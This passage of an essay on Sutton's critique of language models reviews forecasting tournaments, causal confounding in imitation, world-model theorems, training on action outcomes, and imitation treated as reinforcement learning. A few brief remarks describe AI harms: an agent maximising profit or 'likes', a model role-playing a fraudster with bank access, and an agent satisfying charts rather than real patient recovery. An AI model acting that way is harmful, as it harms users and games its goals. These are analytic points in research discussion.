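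From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a forecasting tournament with 173 AI systems, or bots, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team, which scored 1.25 points per question below the team of professionals, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. These gaps mean that the bots assigned the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did in 2025 and about 1% less in 2026. Individual professionals still took nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together.

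On 5 September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest between people and machines, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other bots came second and fifth. Entrants predicted, among other things, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, owned the winning bot and put less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars into it. The newspaper adds that the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and that a four-month contest provides little evidence about forecasts for the coming years.

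Another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing ForecastBench, compares AI systems with the best forecasters, often called superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

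Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had last asked the superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and was comparing new systems with an old result. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and plans a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026) argued that a system can do well on some ForecastBench questions by repeating what people think. This criticism matters more for Sutton's argument. The questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the systems receive the current market price, which already reflects the bettors' combined estimate of the probability. By 11 August the test had included 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons.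 The criticism doesn't apply to the questions that ForecastBench generates from share prices, economic statistics and similar data, where several systems also match or beat the superforecasters.

None of the systems that did best is simply a base model, as the details of five of them show.

| System | Result in 2026 | Search tools | Training specially for forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Liang's bot | Won the summer Metaculus Cup | Unknown | Unknown |
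| GreeneiBot2 | First of 173 bots in Metaculus's spring tournament | Several news and web search services | None in its maker's description |
| Metaculus's own GPT-5.1 bot | 18th in the same tournament | A news search service | None, only a standard prompt of about 30 lines |
| Cassi AI | First on ForecastBench in July | Yes, in several stages | None in the institute's description |
| Torchcast | First on ForecastBench's early results | Gathers evidence for each question | Yes, with commercial models alongside its own |

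The commercial models in these systems had also gone through later training, including reinforcement learning, and this training seems to matter. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The tournaments therefore don't show how well next-token prediction would do without the other training.

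The contribution of the search tools is less clear. Metaculus ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven research arrangements, including no research. The usual news search did better than no research, but the difference could be due to chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines (2026)*, by a forecaster who works with the forecasting company Preseen, gives research much more credit. He thinks language models generally have worse judgement than people because they lack the feeling for how things go that comes from living, but in his experience they make up for it by reading. In half an hour a model can do research that would take him a week, and Preseen's system has worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. His account is compatible with Sutton's view that experience teaches things that text does not, but it also shows how far a system can get with text.

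The tournaments show that a system built around a language model can predict events, often about as well as the best people, when its forecasts are scored only against what happens. Pretraining is not the only cause, but it gives the systems much of their background knowledge. Sutton's claim that language models predict people's words and not events correctly describes the pretraining loss, but you can't infer from it what a model can do after training.

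### The dispute over "world model"

Sutton could reply that predicting events is still not the same as having a model of the world. Patel objected to this kind of reply in October 2025. He wrote that people who don't count what language models have learned as a world model are defining the term by the process they think is necessary to build one, not by the abilities it implies.

This is a fair criticism of what Sutton said in the interview. He argued that language models have no world model because they copy people who have one, but that is a fact about where their knowledge came from. By that reasoning, a system that forecast every election correctly would still have no model of politics if it had learned everything from newspapers. Patel's own evidence is weaker, and the forecasting results would have supported his case better. He says that he uses language models to teach himself biology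 and history, but you would expect copying to produce good explanations of things that many people have already explained.

Sutton's best answer is his strict definition, the transition model, which describes an ability to predict the results of actions. Somebody who can predict rain perfectly may not know whether spraying chemicals into a cloud would cause it. Similarly, the model that fits ellipses can predict where an undisturbed planet will be next year, but it can't predict from the ellipse alone where the planet would go after a collision. A system that could predict the results of actions would have a transition model even if it had learned everything from books, so Patel's charge doesn't apply to this definition.

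Sutton's 2001 notes on verification suggest that the process still matters as a reason for trust. A model trained on journals that omit most failures will produce a confident 68%, and nothing in pretraining reveals the mistake. But forecasting companies do check their systems against events. The Hindustan Times article explains that they give a system only the information available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened, and then change its instructions or sources. People still decide what to correct here, much as they did with CYC.

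The strict definition also makes the evidence for language models look weaker. Othello moves, orbits and most tournament questions concern what will happen if the predictor does not intervene. Questions about what would happen if somebody acted differently are closer to what Sutton has in mind. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The specialists he spoke to in 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Even these questions do not meet the strict definition. An election result and a crash may have a common cause, so a forecaster can get the connection right without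 knowing what the election itself would change.

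## Can a model trained on records predict the results of its own actions?

People's actions and what happens afterwards can also have a common cause, like the election result and the stock market crash, so a model might train on thousands of accurate accounts of an action and its outcome and still be wrong about what the action would do. This is the strongest form of Sutton's objection, because it applies even when every document is true and describes events instead of opinions. It rests on the difference between observation (seeing that somebody took an action) and intervention (taking the action yourself).

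### The doctors' records

Suppose half the patients with some illness have severe cases and half have mild ones. Doctors can tell them apart and give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug helps both groups.

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |

Out of 1,000 patients, 500 get the drug. Of these, 450 have severe cases and 225 of them recover, while 50 have mild cases and 45 of them recover. In total, 270 of the 500 treated patients recover, or 54%. Among the 500 patients who don't get the drug, only 50 have severe cases, and 375 of the 500 recover, or 75%.

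If the records list only the treatment and the outcome, the best predictor puts the probability of recovery at 54% after "drug" and 75% after "no drug". Both figures are correct for the patients these doctors saw. But a model that used them to choose treatments would withhold the drug from everyone, and 55% of patients would recover, compared with 70% if everyone got the drug.

The calculations behind 54% and 70% use the same recovery rates with different weights:

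P(recovery | drug) = 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The word "do" marks an intervention, in notation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The weights in the top line are the shares of severe and mild cases among the patients the doctors chose to treat. The weights in the bottom line are the shares among all patients, because deciding to treat everyone doesn't make anyone's illness more severe. Severity is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

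More records of this kind wouldn't help, and neither would copying the doctors. A model that can't see severity can copy only how often the doctors prescribe the drug, so it would give the drug to half its patients at random. Then 62.5% of patients would recover, compared with 64.5% under the doctors.

The error disappears if every record includes the severity of the case. The predictor then learns the four figures in the table, which are also correct for interventions, because among equally severe cases the doctors' choice doesn't depend on anything that affects recovery. The records must include both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If the doctors had treated every severe case, nobody could learn from the records what happens to severe cases without the drug.

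Reports of randomised trials also contain the right answer. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, half of the treated patients are severe cases and 70% of all treated patients recover, so a model trained on the report learns the drug's effect without treating anyone. How much a model can learn about the results of actions from text therefore depends on how the people in the text chose their actions and whether they wrote down their reasons.

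### When a model treats its own action as evidence

The problem gets worse when a model acts on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The records don't include the fact that the expert knew where the prize was.

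When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in every record the chosen box contained the prize. The correct probability is still 50%. The model treats its own random choice as evidence about the contents of the boxes. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The model that copies the doctors would make the same mistake. After giving a patient the drug at random, it would assign a 90% probability to the case being severe, when the true probability is 50%. If the doctors usually send severe cases to intensive care, the model would do the same with most of the patients it had given the drug, including many mild cases.

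Over several rounds, the mistake can grow. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that a model trained to imitate this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is an ordinary arm as it is if arm 3 is the best one, so the odds that arm 3 is best should fall to a third. But the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, and the model treats its own pull as though the expert had made it. The odds therefore change by

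6 × 1/3 = 2

which means that they double after a loss. In one run the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times and arm 1 was the best. Two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. When the program left out the factor of six, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic holds without them.

Leaving out that factor is the correct way to treat an intervention. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Reinforcement learning normally avoids the mistake of including the factor, because it treats the agent's action as an input rather than as data to explain.

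A language model is vulnerable to this error because the network processes its own words and the user's in the same way, as one sequence of tokens. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that claims cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. They expect the error to be small if the conversation reveals the hidden facts, as when records state severity. It can be large if the conversation is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more.

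They also describe a training method that corrects it, called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do and then picks its own action, which becomes part of the history. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave that action. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model also learns to predict this response. When the model opens boxes at random, half of them contain frogs, so it can no longer learn that the box it opens always has the prize.

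Recordings can't replace this training. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Other recordings show the expert opening box 2, but in all of those the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues therefore concluded that a model cannot in general learn to act like the expert from recordings alone, without added assumptions about what the expert knew. This provides a precise reason for Sutton's preference for learning from one's own actions, but only where the records leave out something that influenced the expert.

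### Learning how to experiment

A model that doesn't know the effect of the drug could still have learned from text how to find out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares this to someone who becomes a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments and then runs new ones.

"Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models" (Lampinen et al., 2023) describes a test in a simple artificial world of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see which others moved, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A network was trained only to copy the expert's actions. In the training episodes D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest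 test changing D was the best way to increase E. The network did the experiments itself, discovered the connection and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had produced the highest value.

In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and the network received a list of them. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had never occurred in its training.

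The copying works here because the expert starts with no more information than the network. In the game with the boxes, the equivalent would be an expert who has to look under both lids before choosing, and whose observations are recorded. The expert's choice then depends only on what is in the record, so the network can copy the reasoning along with the action.

Explanations helped when the data were ambiguous. In another test, the rewarded object always differed from all the others in shape, colour and texture, so the results didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the features were separated. Human writing is full of explanations, which is one reason to expect models to learn more from it than from records of only actions and outcomes.

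Lampinen and colleagues then tried a text version with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They put four worked examples into its input, and the feature that mattered in each was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples by how well they worked on the other two features, so this tests what the model can do with good preparation. Chinchilla is long out of date, but the result is useful evidence because the model was trained only on next-token prediction, so no other kind of training can explain it.

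Pearl claimed that a system that only optimises some property of observed data can never reason about actions, whatever the property is. Lampinen and colleagues replied that a scientific paper about an experiment still provides experimental evidence, not just observations, to someone who only reads it. This seems right, and it also applies to accounts of how programmers found a bug.

To learn whether a new drug works when nobody has written about it, a model that knows how to run a trial must also be able to run one. The trial would need about 160 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 70% and 55% by the usual statistical standard. Lampinen and colleagues used much smaller worlds than a hospital, with few possible experiments. They expected training on a model's own actions to produce more reliable strategies than copying alone.

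### What success at long tasks implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took a different approach and asked what must be true of an agent that succeeds, whatever its training. They proved that an agent which is competent at enough goals with several steps must have learned a transition model. They use the term in Sutton's strict sense, as the probability P that a particular situation will follow if the agent takes a particular action. The theorem applies under these conditions:

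- The environment has a finite number of situations and at least two actions, the agent can get from any situation to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole situation, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between sequences like these.
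- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer who knows only how the agent chooses can then estimate every P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent will pull it 20 times and must choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. A perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 13 or less and "at most k" when k is 14 or more. The switch comes at 14, and 14 divided by 20 is 0.7, the probability that the lever opens the door. The agent may never have calculated this probability, but it couldn't choose correctly for every k unless its choices depended on it.

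The formula also shows how competent the agent must be. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If it can manage goals with 11 steps, the formula guarantees an estimate for the lever within 22 percentage points of the true value. With 101 steps the figure is 7 points, and with 1,001 steps it is 2. To be sure of distinguishing a 70% chance from a 55% one, an observer would need an agent that was good at goals with about a hundred steps.

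The guarantee does not hold for agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. An agent that only has to open the door on its next move has to pick the lever most likely to work, but it doesn't need the probability that the lever will work.

In practice, the method works somewhat better than the theorem guarantees. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the average error of the estimates still fell as the agents got better at longer goals. These agents had trained on the results of random actions, which are like the results of a randomised trial, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could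 become as capable by training on an expert's records.

The theorem also excludes the drug example, because it requires the agent to see everything relevant, and severity was hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this condition and also allows agents to choose at random, provided that they reach more than half of the best possible chance of success. But the goals still have to concern the real situation, even if the agent can't see whether it has achieved them. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. In the extreme case, an agent that always observes the same thing can perform perfectly on such goals while knowing nothing about its environment. For the result to apply in a hospital, an agent has to succeed at making patients recover, not only at producing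 charts that record a recovery.

The theorem therefore weakens Sutton's argument from training, because a model trained only on text must have a transition model if it is competent at enough long goals. But the theorem doesn't show that any language model is that competent. A program that can complete many long jobs may still fail at others, and the conditions allow no complete failures among the goals used in the proof. Sutton could also use the theorem to argue that if training on text can't produce an accurate transition model, no amount of it will produce an agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks.

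Richens and colleagues add that their theorem is about what information an agent's choices contain, and doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could have learned good responses to many goals without ever considering what would happen if it did something else, even though an observer could work that out from its responses.

### Training on what actions do

Developers can write documents that consist of actions and their results, and train a model on them with the same next-token loss. They don't have to rely on a transition model emerging from ordinary documents.

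Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team did this for computer code. Programmers usually publish their programs without a record of what happens inside the computer when each line runs. The team made such records by running more than 120 million short Python functions and saving the values of the variables before and after each line. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights that the team trained on these records between pretraining and its later training. The model has to predict the new values that result from each action, which here is a line of code.

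The team also had language models do software tasks, such as repairing a program in which somebody had deliberately swapped two variables. This produced 3 million recordings of commands and the computer's responses. The team kept the failed attempts, because the response to a command shows what the command does even when it doesn't fix the bug. They trained the model on both the commands and the responses, but excluded half of the responses from the loss because they were repetitive.

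The finished model scored 94.3% on a test of predicting what short programs will output. This shows that next-token prediction can be part of training a good transition model for code, which counts against the claim that such training teaches only what people would say. But we can't tell from the score how much the recordings contributed, because the model also had ordinary pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning.

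Code is also an unusually easy case. A line of Python does the same thing no matter who wrote it or why, as long as it works with the same values. If the record includes those values, seeing the line run is therefore as informative as running it yourself, just as the doctors' records were reliable once they stated severity. Meta's recordings leave out some of this information, such as variables shared across the whole program and effects outside it. If a function depends on a file that isn't in the recording, a fact that affects the result is again hidden from the model.

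In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what a model gains from seeing the results of its own actions. They started with recordings of experts doing tasks such as shopping online, planning trips and moving objects around a house described in text. At each step, the language model suggested alternatives to the expert's action, and a program carried them out and recorded what happened, without giving the model a reward. If the model entered an invalid date on a flight-booking page, for example, the record would include the error message.

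Zhang and colleagues used these results in two ways. They trained some models to predict the result of each action before training them to copy the expert. They had other models explain why the expert's action was better, based on what each action had led to, then trained those models to give the explanation followed by the expert's action. They tested both methods on eight sets of tasks, using three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Both did better than copying alone in every case, by 0.6 to 18.4 points.

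| Task | Model | Copying alone | With predicted results | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| Travel planning | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Household tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Realistic websites | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Predicting results helped most in the online shop, where the pages respond predictably. Explanations helped more with travel plans, which have to satisfy several requirements at once. On the realistic websites, the models still failed more than nine times out of ten.

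Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the results of the actions or only from having more text to train on. They trained a model on explanations of the expert's actions that it had written without seeing what the alternatives led to. Its success rate in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, while training on explanations based on real results raised it to 58.2%. This is good evidence that the results mattered.

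Learning to predict results also helped on unfamiliar household tasks, where the larger Llama model succeeded 63.3% of the time after copying alone and 78.1% after this training. The gain on familiar tasks was only 5.4 points. If copying had already taught the model what its actions do, this training would have had less to add.

The experiment supports part of Sutton's objection, because imitation left out something useful that the models could learn only by acting. But it shows that a language model can learn this with the usual training loss and without being retrained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on a small piece of the stream of experience that Sutton described to Patel. The model's suggestions depend only on its input, so they avoid the problem with the doctors' records, where the choice of treatment reflected something the records didn't include.

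It was a very small piece, however, because each alternative was a single step away from something an expert had done. The data didn't show where a long series of the models' own decisions would lead. The models also still needed the expert's example to learn which action to prefer. Reinforcement learning can teach this instead where a reward is available. In the three sets of tasks where Zhang and colleagues added it, the models that had been trained on the results of their own actions still outperformed those that hadn't.

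*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) applies the idea to environments in general. It describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which other language models work, and argues that research on such agents has focused almost entirely on how they choose actions. The simulator can be separate from the agent, or one model can learn both to act and to predict what its actions will do. The paper supports this by citing a proof that general agents must have learned a world model. The proof is a reason to expect a good agent to have a world model, but it doesn't show that teaching a model to predict consequences will make it a good agent. The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured are better evidence for that.

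A simulator can also pass on the errors in its training data. If it learned about a hospital from the doctors' records without the severity of each patient's illness, 54% of treated patients in the simulation would recover, compared with 75% of untreated ones. An agent that practised there would learn from the results of its own actions, as Sutton recommends, but it would learn to withhold the drug. To catch such an error, testers have to compare the simulator's predictions with the results of randomly chosen actions in the real environment.

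## Does next-token prediction give a model a goal or a standard of correctness?

An agent that can predict the results of its actions still needs to know which results to aim for. Sutton told Patel that language models have no such aim, but he ran together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Training a model to predict text doesn't set it a goal about the world.
- The trained model doesn't pursue any goal.
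- Nothing makes what the model says right or wrong.

Patel conceded almost at once that next-token prediction is "not a goal about the external world". The trained model could still pursue a goal, because the training objective determines how a program adjusts the weights, and the finished network may behave in ways that the objective doesn't mention. For example, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network only to copy an expert, yet it made a variable as large as possible in a situation that its training had never included. Someone predicting what this network would do next could reasonably assume that it was trying to make the variable large.

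Pretraining provides a standard for probabilities but not for choosing a word. In the example of the two balls, the loss is lowest when the model gives "together" a probability of 20%, so 20% is correct and 50% is a mistake. But a model that has learned the 80/20 split perfectly may answer "together" or "the heavier", and the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Sutton's remark that there is "no right thing to say" fits this case. "The heavier" is still false, as anyone can find out by dropping the balls. A base model's statements can therefore be right or wrong, but pretraining compares its predictions only with what people wrote. This narrower claim is enough for Sutton's argument, and it is close to his 2001 demand that a system be able to verify its own knowledge.

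### Imitation as reinforcement learning one token at a time

Patel's main reply was that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind. In the interview, he compared a model's early guesses to a child trying to say a word and getting it wrong. He later wrote that imitation is reinforcement learning in which each episode, or complete attempt, is one token long. The model guesses the token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted the real one.

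The mathematics supports much of this. Suppose that the model gives each possible token y a probability p(y), and that the writer's next token was y*. A reinforcement learner picks one token using these probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it picked y* and 0 if it didn't. Its expected reward is

Σ p(y) × reward(y) = p(y*)

because every other term is zero. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that increases this number fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. Pretraining instead uses the gradient of ln p(y*). By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm,

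∇p(y*) = p(y*) × ∇ln p(y*)

The expected reinforcement learning update is therefore the pretraining update multiplied by the probability that the model gave the writer's token. The two updates point in the same direction, but if that probability is 1%, the expected reinforcement learning update is a hundredth as large. This is because the model picks the writer's token only about once in a hundred tries. That try produces a full pretraining update, while the other ninety-nine get no reward and produce no update. The model would need 69 tries to have an even chance of getting at least one reward.

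In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived the same link starting from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example replies. They showed that the SFT gradient equals the gradient of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact match, divided by the probability the model gives the example. They then cancelled this division by multiplying the loss by the same probability, which makes training behave like the one-token learner above, except that the model doesn't need to guess.

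Cancelling the weight improved a model's results on maths problems but worsened them on factual questions. Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems. Its average score on five maths tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary training and to 31.6% with the weight cancelled. On factual questions that people could answer from Wikipedia, ordinary training raised a model's score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while cancelling the weight lowered it to 30.1%. The factual test was only one exploratory experiment, but its result is what we would expect from the equation. A fact that the model doesn't know has a low probability, so a model whose updates shrink with that probability hardly learns it. Ordinary training, which imitates the text, teaches the model such a fact much faster, provided that somebody has written it down.

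The length of Patel's episode, only one token, also matters. If the reward depended on matching a whole reply of 100 tokens, a model that gave each of the writer's tokens a 90% probability would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. When Wu and colleagues multiplied the loss by the probability of the whole reply, the maths score stayed at about 15.8%, no better than before training.

### Where the comparison breaks down

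The equation describes a single document, and documents disagree. With the two balls, a learner that gets a reward for matching the writer has an expected reward of

0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.8 − 0.6q

where q is its probability of saying "together". This is highest when q is zero. At 20%, where pretraining would stop, the learner matches the writer 68% of the time, but it can reach 80% by always saying "the heavier". The equation explains why, since the more popular answer gets larger updates and so becomes more popular still.

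| What determines the reward | Final probability of "together" |
|---|---|
| The logarithm of the probability given to the writer's word | 20% |
| Whether the learner picked the writer's word | Nearly 0% |
| Whether the learner's word fits how the balls land | Nearly 100% |

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their maths models. Ordinary training mostly raised the lower probabilities, while training with the weight cancelled pushed some tokens up and others down. The least likely tokens afterwards were generally connecting words and punctuation, where a writer often has several acceptable choices.

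Patel could avoid this difference by treating the model's whole list of probabilities as its action, and the logarithm of the probability it gave to the writer's actual next token as its reward. Pretraining would then be the same as reinforcement learning. But by the same reasoning, a program that fits a straight line to points would also be a reinforcement learner, so we learn little from the equivalence about whether a language model has a goal.

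Sutton objected that a model that predicts tokens doesn't influence them. In chess, a move changes the position, and its reward may come forty moves later. A model that predicts a grandmaster's moves is scored immediately on each one. If it predicts a blunder, the record continues with the grandmaster's move, so the model never has to play from the position after the blunder. Because each token is its own episode, no reward is delayed, and the learner doesn't need planning or a value function.

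However, the ball-dropper's answers don't change how the balls fall. Barto and Sutton's textbook still treats such one-step problems as a simple form of reinforcement learning. Sutton said in an interview on the website AIhub that the modern way to formulate a goal is as a reward, and he told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. On that definition, matching a writer's word can be a goal, although not a very interesting one. Neither the ball-dropper nor the one-token learner influences what it predicts, so the difference between them is that one's reward depends on how the balls fall and the other's on the word a person wrote. Patel accepts that the target in imitation is only what a human was likely to say.

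### The recipe and the cake

Silver and Sutton make a similar distinction within reinforcement learning, between human prejudgement and grounded reward, which measures a result of the agent's action. In their cake example, the expert who approves the recipe and the person who eats the cake are both people, so the distinction depends on whether they judge before or after the result.

Suppose that an agent can choose between three recipes, which an expert scores out of ten before anyone bakes them:

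| Cake | Expert's score for the recipe | Average score from people who ate it |
|---|---|---|
| Butter sponge | 8 | 7 |
| Carrot | 7 | 6 |
| Chocolate and beetroot | 3 | 9 |

An agent that trains on the expert's scores will learn to recommend the sponge, and more training won't help because the sponge already has the highest score. An agent that trains on the eaters' scores will learn to recommend the chocolate and beetroot cake if it tries that recipe often enough. Silver and Sutton think that prejudgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance because the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater undervalues.

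An agent trained on an expert's judgement is limited by what the expert can recognise as good, which may be well above what the expert can make. If the agent invents a better sponge cake than the expert has ever baked, an expert who can tell this from the recipe will give it a high score. Silver and Sutton's argument therefore doesn't support their stronger claim that reinforcement learning based on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

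Grounded rewards also have drawbacks. Somebody has to bake the cake before anyone can score it, and the eaters' scores will favour sugar without measuring what it does to their teeth. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes profit and "likes" as well as health measurements, and an agent could do a lot of harm by maximising some of these. They suggest a second network that chooses what to reward according to the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later satisfaction would help to adjust it, so people would still make the final judgement, but after experiencing the results.

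Silver and Sutton count training on human preferences as prejudgement. In this training, unlike in pretraining, the model writes the whole reply itself, so each token affects the ones after it. But the reward is only a prediction of what a rater would prefer, and usually nobody tests the reply.

They add that human experts replaced the value function in this method. An agent keeps correcting its value function as it observes later events, but the rater's original choice doesn't change if a user follows the model's advice and the advice fails.

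I would not put every human preference in the same category, since it depends on the request.

A rater who marks a joke as funny because it made them laugh is reporting a result. A rater who prefers one reply about how to treat a rash is guessing, unless somebody has tried the treatment. A programmer who runs the model's code before judging it is in between, because they have seen that the program works but not whether it is useful to the customer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards automates the check, but only for results that a program can measure.

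Training on preferences also changes what the model's probabilities describe. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with versions of the same models trained this way. The later versions were consistently worse at predicting text, and further training on prediction didn't bring them back to the level of the base models. For example, if raters' preferences push the probability of "the heavier" in the two-ball case from 80% to 99%, the average loss on the original documents rises from 0.50 to 0.93 nats. Sutton's description of a system that predicts what a person would say therefore fits a base model better than it fits a chatbot.

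### Characters with goals

Even a base model can write as someone with goals. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting a document well requires inferring something about its author's beliefs and goals, and that these inferences can guide what the model writes next.

Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia that had three kinds of author in equal numbers. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that weren't labeled by author. Of the articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% were consistent with a B author, and the rest were consistent only with an author who believed both sets. A probe could identify the kind of author from the network's internal numbers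 98% of the time. When Andreas set those numbers to their average for A articles, 89% of the output was A statements.

Andreas concluded that the network as a whole was not an agent, because it contradicted itself from one article to the next, but could easily be made to act like one. He also gave a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When the story said Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. That model had some training after pretraining, so the example shows that a language model can do this, but not that prediction alone taught it to.

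The choice of character can also affect how often a model tells the truth. Andreas describes an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary introduction, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the introduction contained conspiracy theories. The model's weights were the same in all three cases. A base model can therefore write as someone who cares about the truth, but the prompt has to supply that standard of correctness.

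In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the characters from the simulator, meaning the base model and the software that picks its tokens. Their example is twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model answering the questions doesn't choose an object at the start. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object. In their view, it doesn't commit to a single character either. A character can appear to have goals, but they argue that the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

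Chess gives a good reason to think that a model can predict what someone with a goal will do without sharing that goal. Suppose a base model continues the record of a game between a beginner and a grandmaster. The beginner wants to win, but a model that predicts well will write the beginner's blunders, even if it could find better moves. It uses the beginner's goal to predict the moves and doesn't choose them in order to win. If it writes the grandmaster's moves instead, it will play as well as it can, and an opponent may not notice that it isn't trying to win.

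Shanahan and colleagues also argue that when a model can send email or use a bank account, it may not matter much in practice whether the model is acting for itself or playing a part. A person defrauded by a model playing a fraudster still loses real money.

Sutton would probably answer that the goals belong to the people whose writing the model imitates, but his own thermostat test makes this hard to defend, because the result can depend on the observer. In Matuschak's summary, a resident can best understand the thermostat as trying to keep the house warm, while a technician who has to repair it should think about how it works. The fraudster's victim is much like the resident, so under Sutton's test, the victim could say that the system has a goal. An engineer who can rewrite the prompt is more like the technician.

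His better answer is that a character's goal has no effect on what the model learns. Pretraining scores the beginner's moves by whether they match the record, and if the model writes a losing game when in use, its weights don't change. Later training can change this by rewarding the model when the character succeeds, and Shanahan and colleagues warned that their distinction between simulator and character might start to break down after reinforcement learning.

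## Is pretraining on human text a useful starting point for learning from experience?

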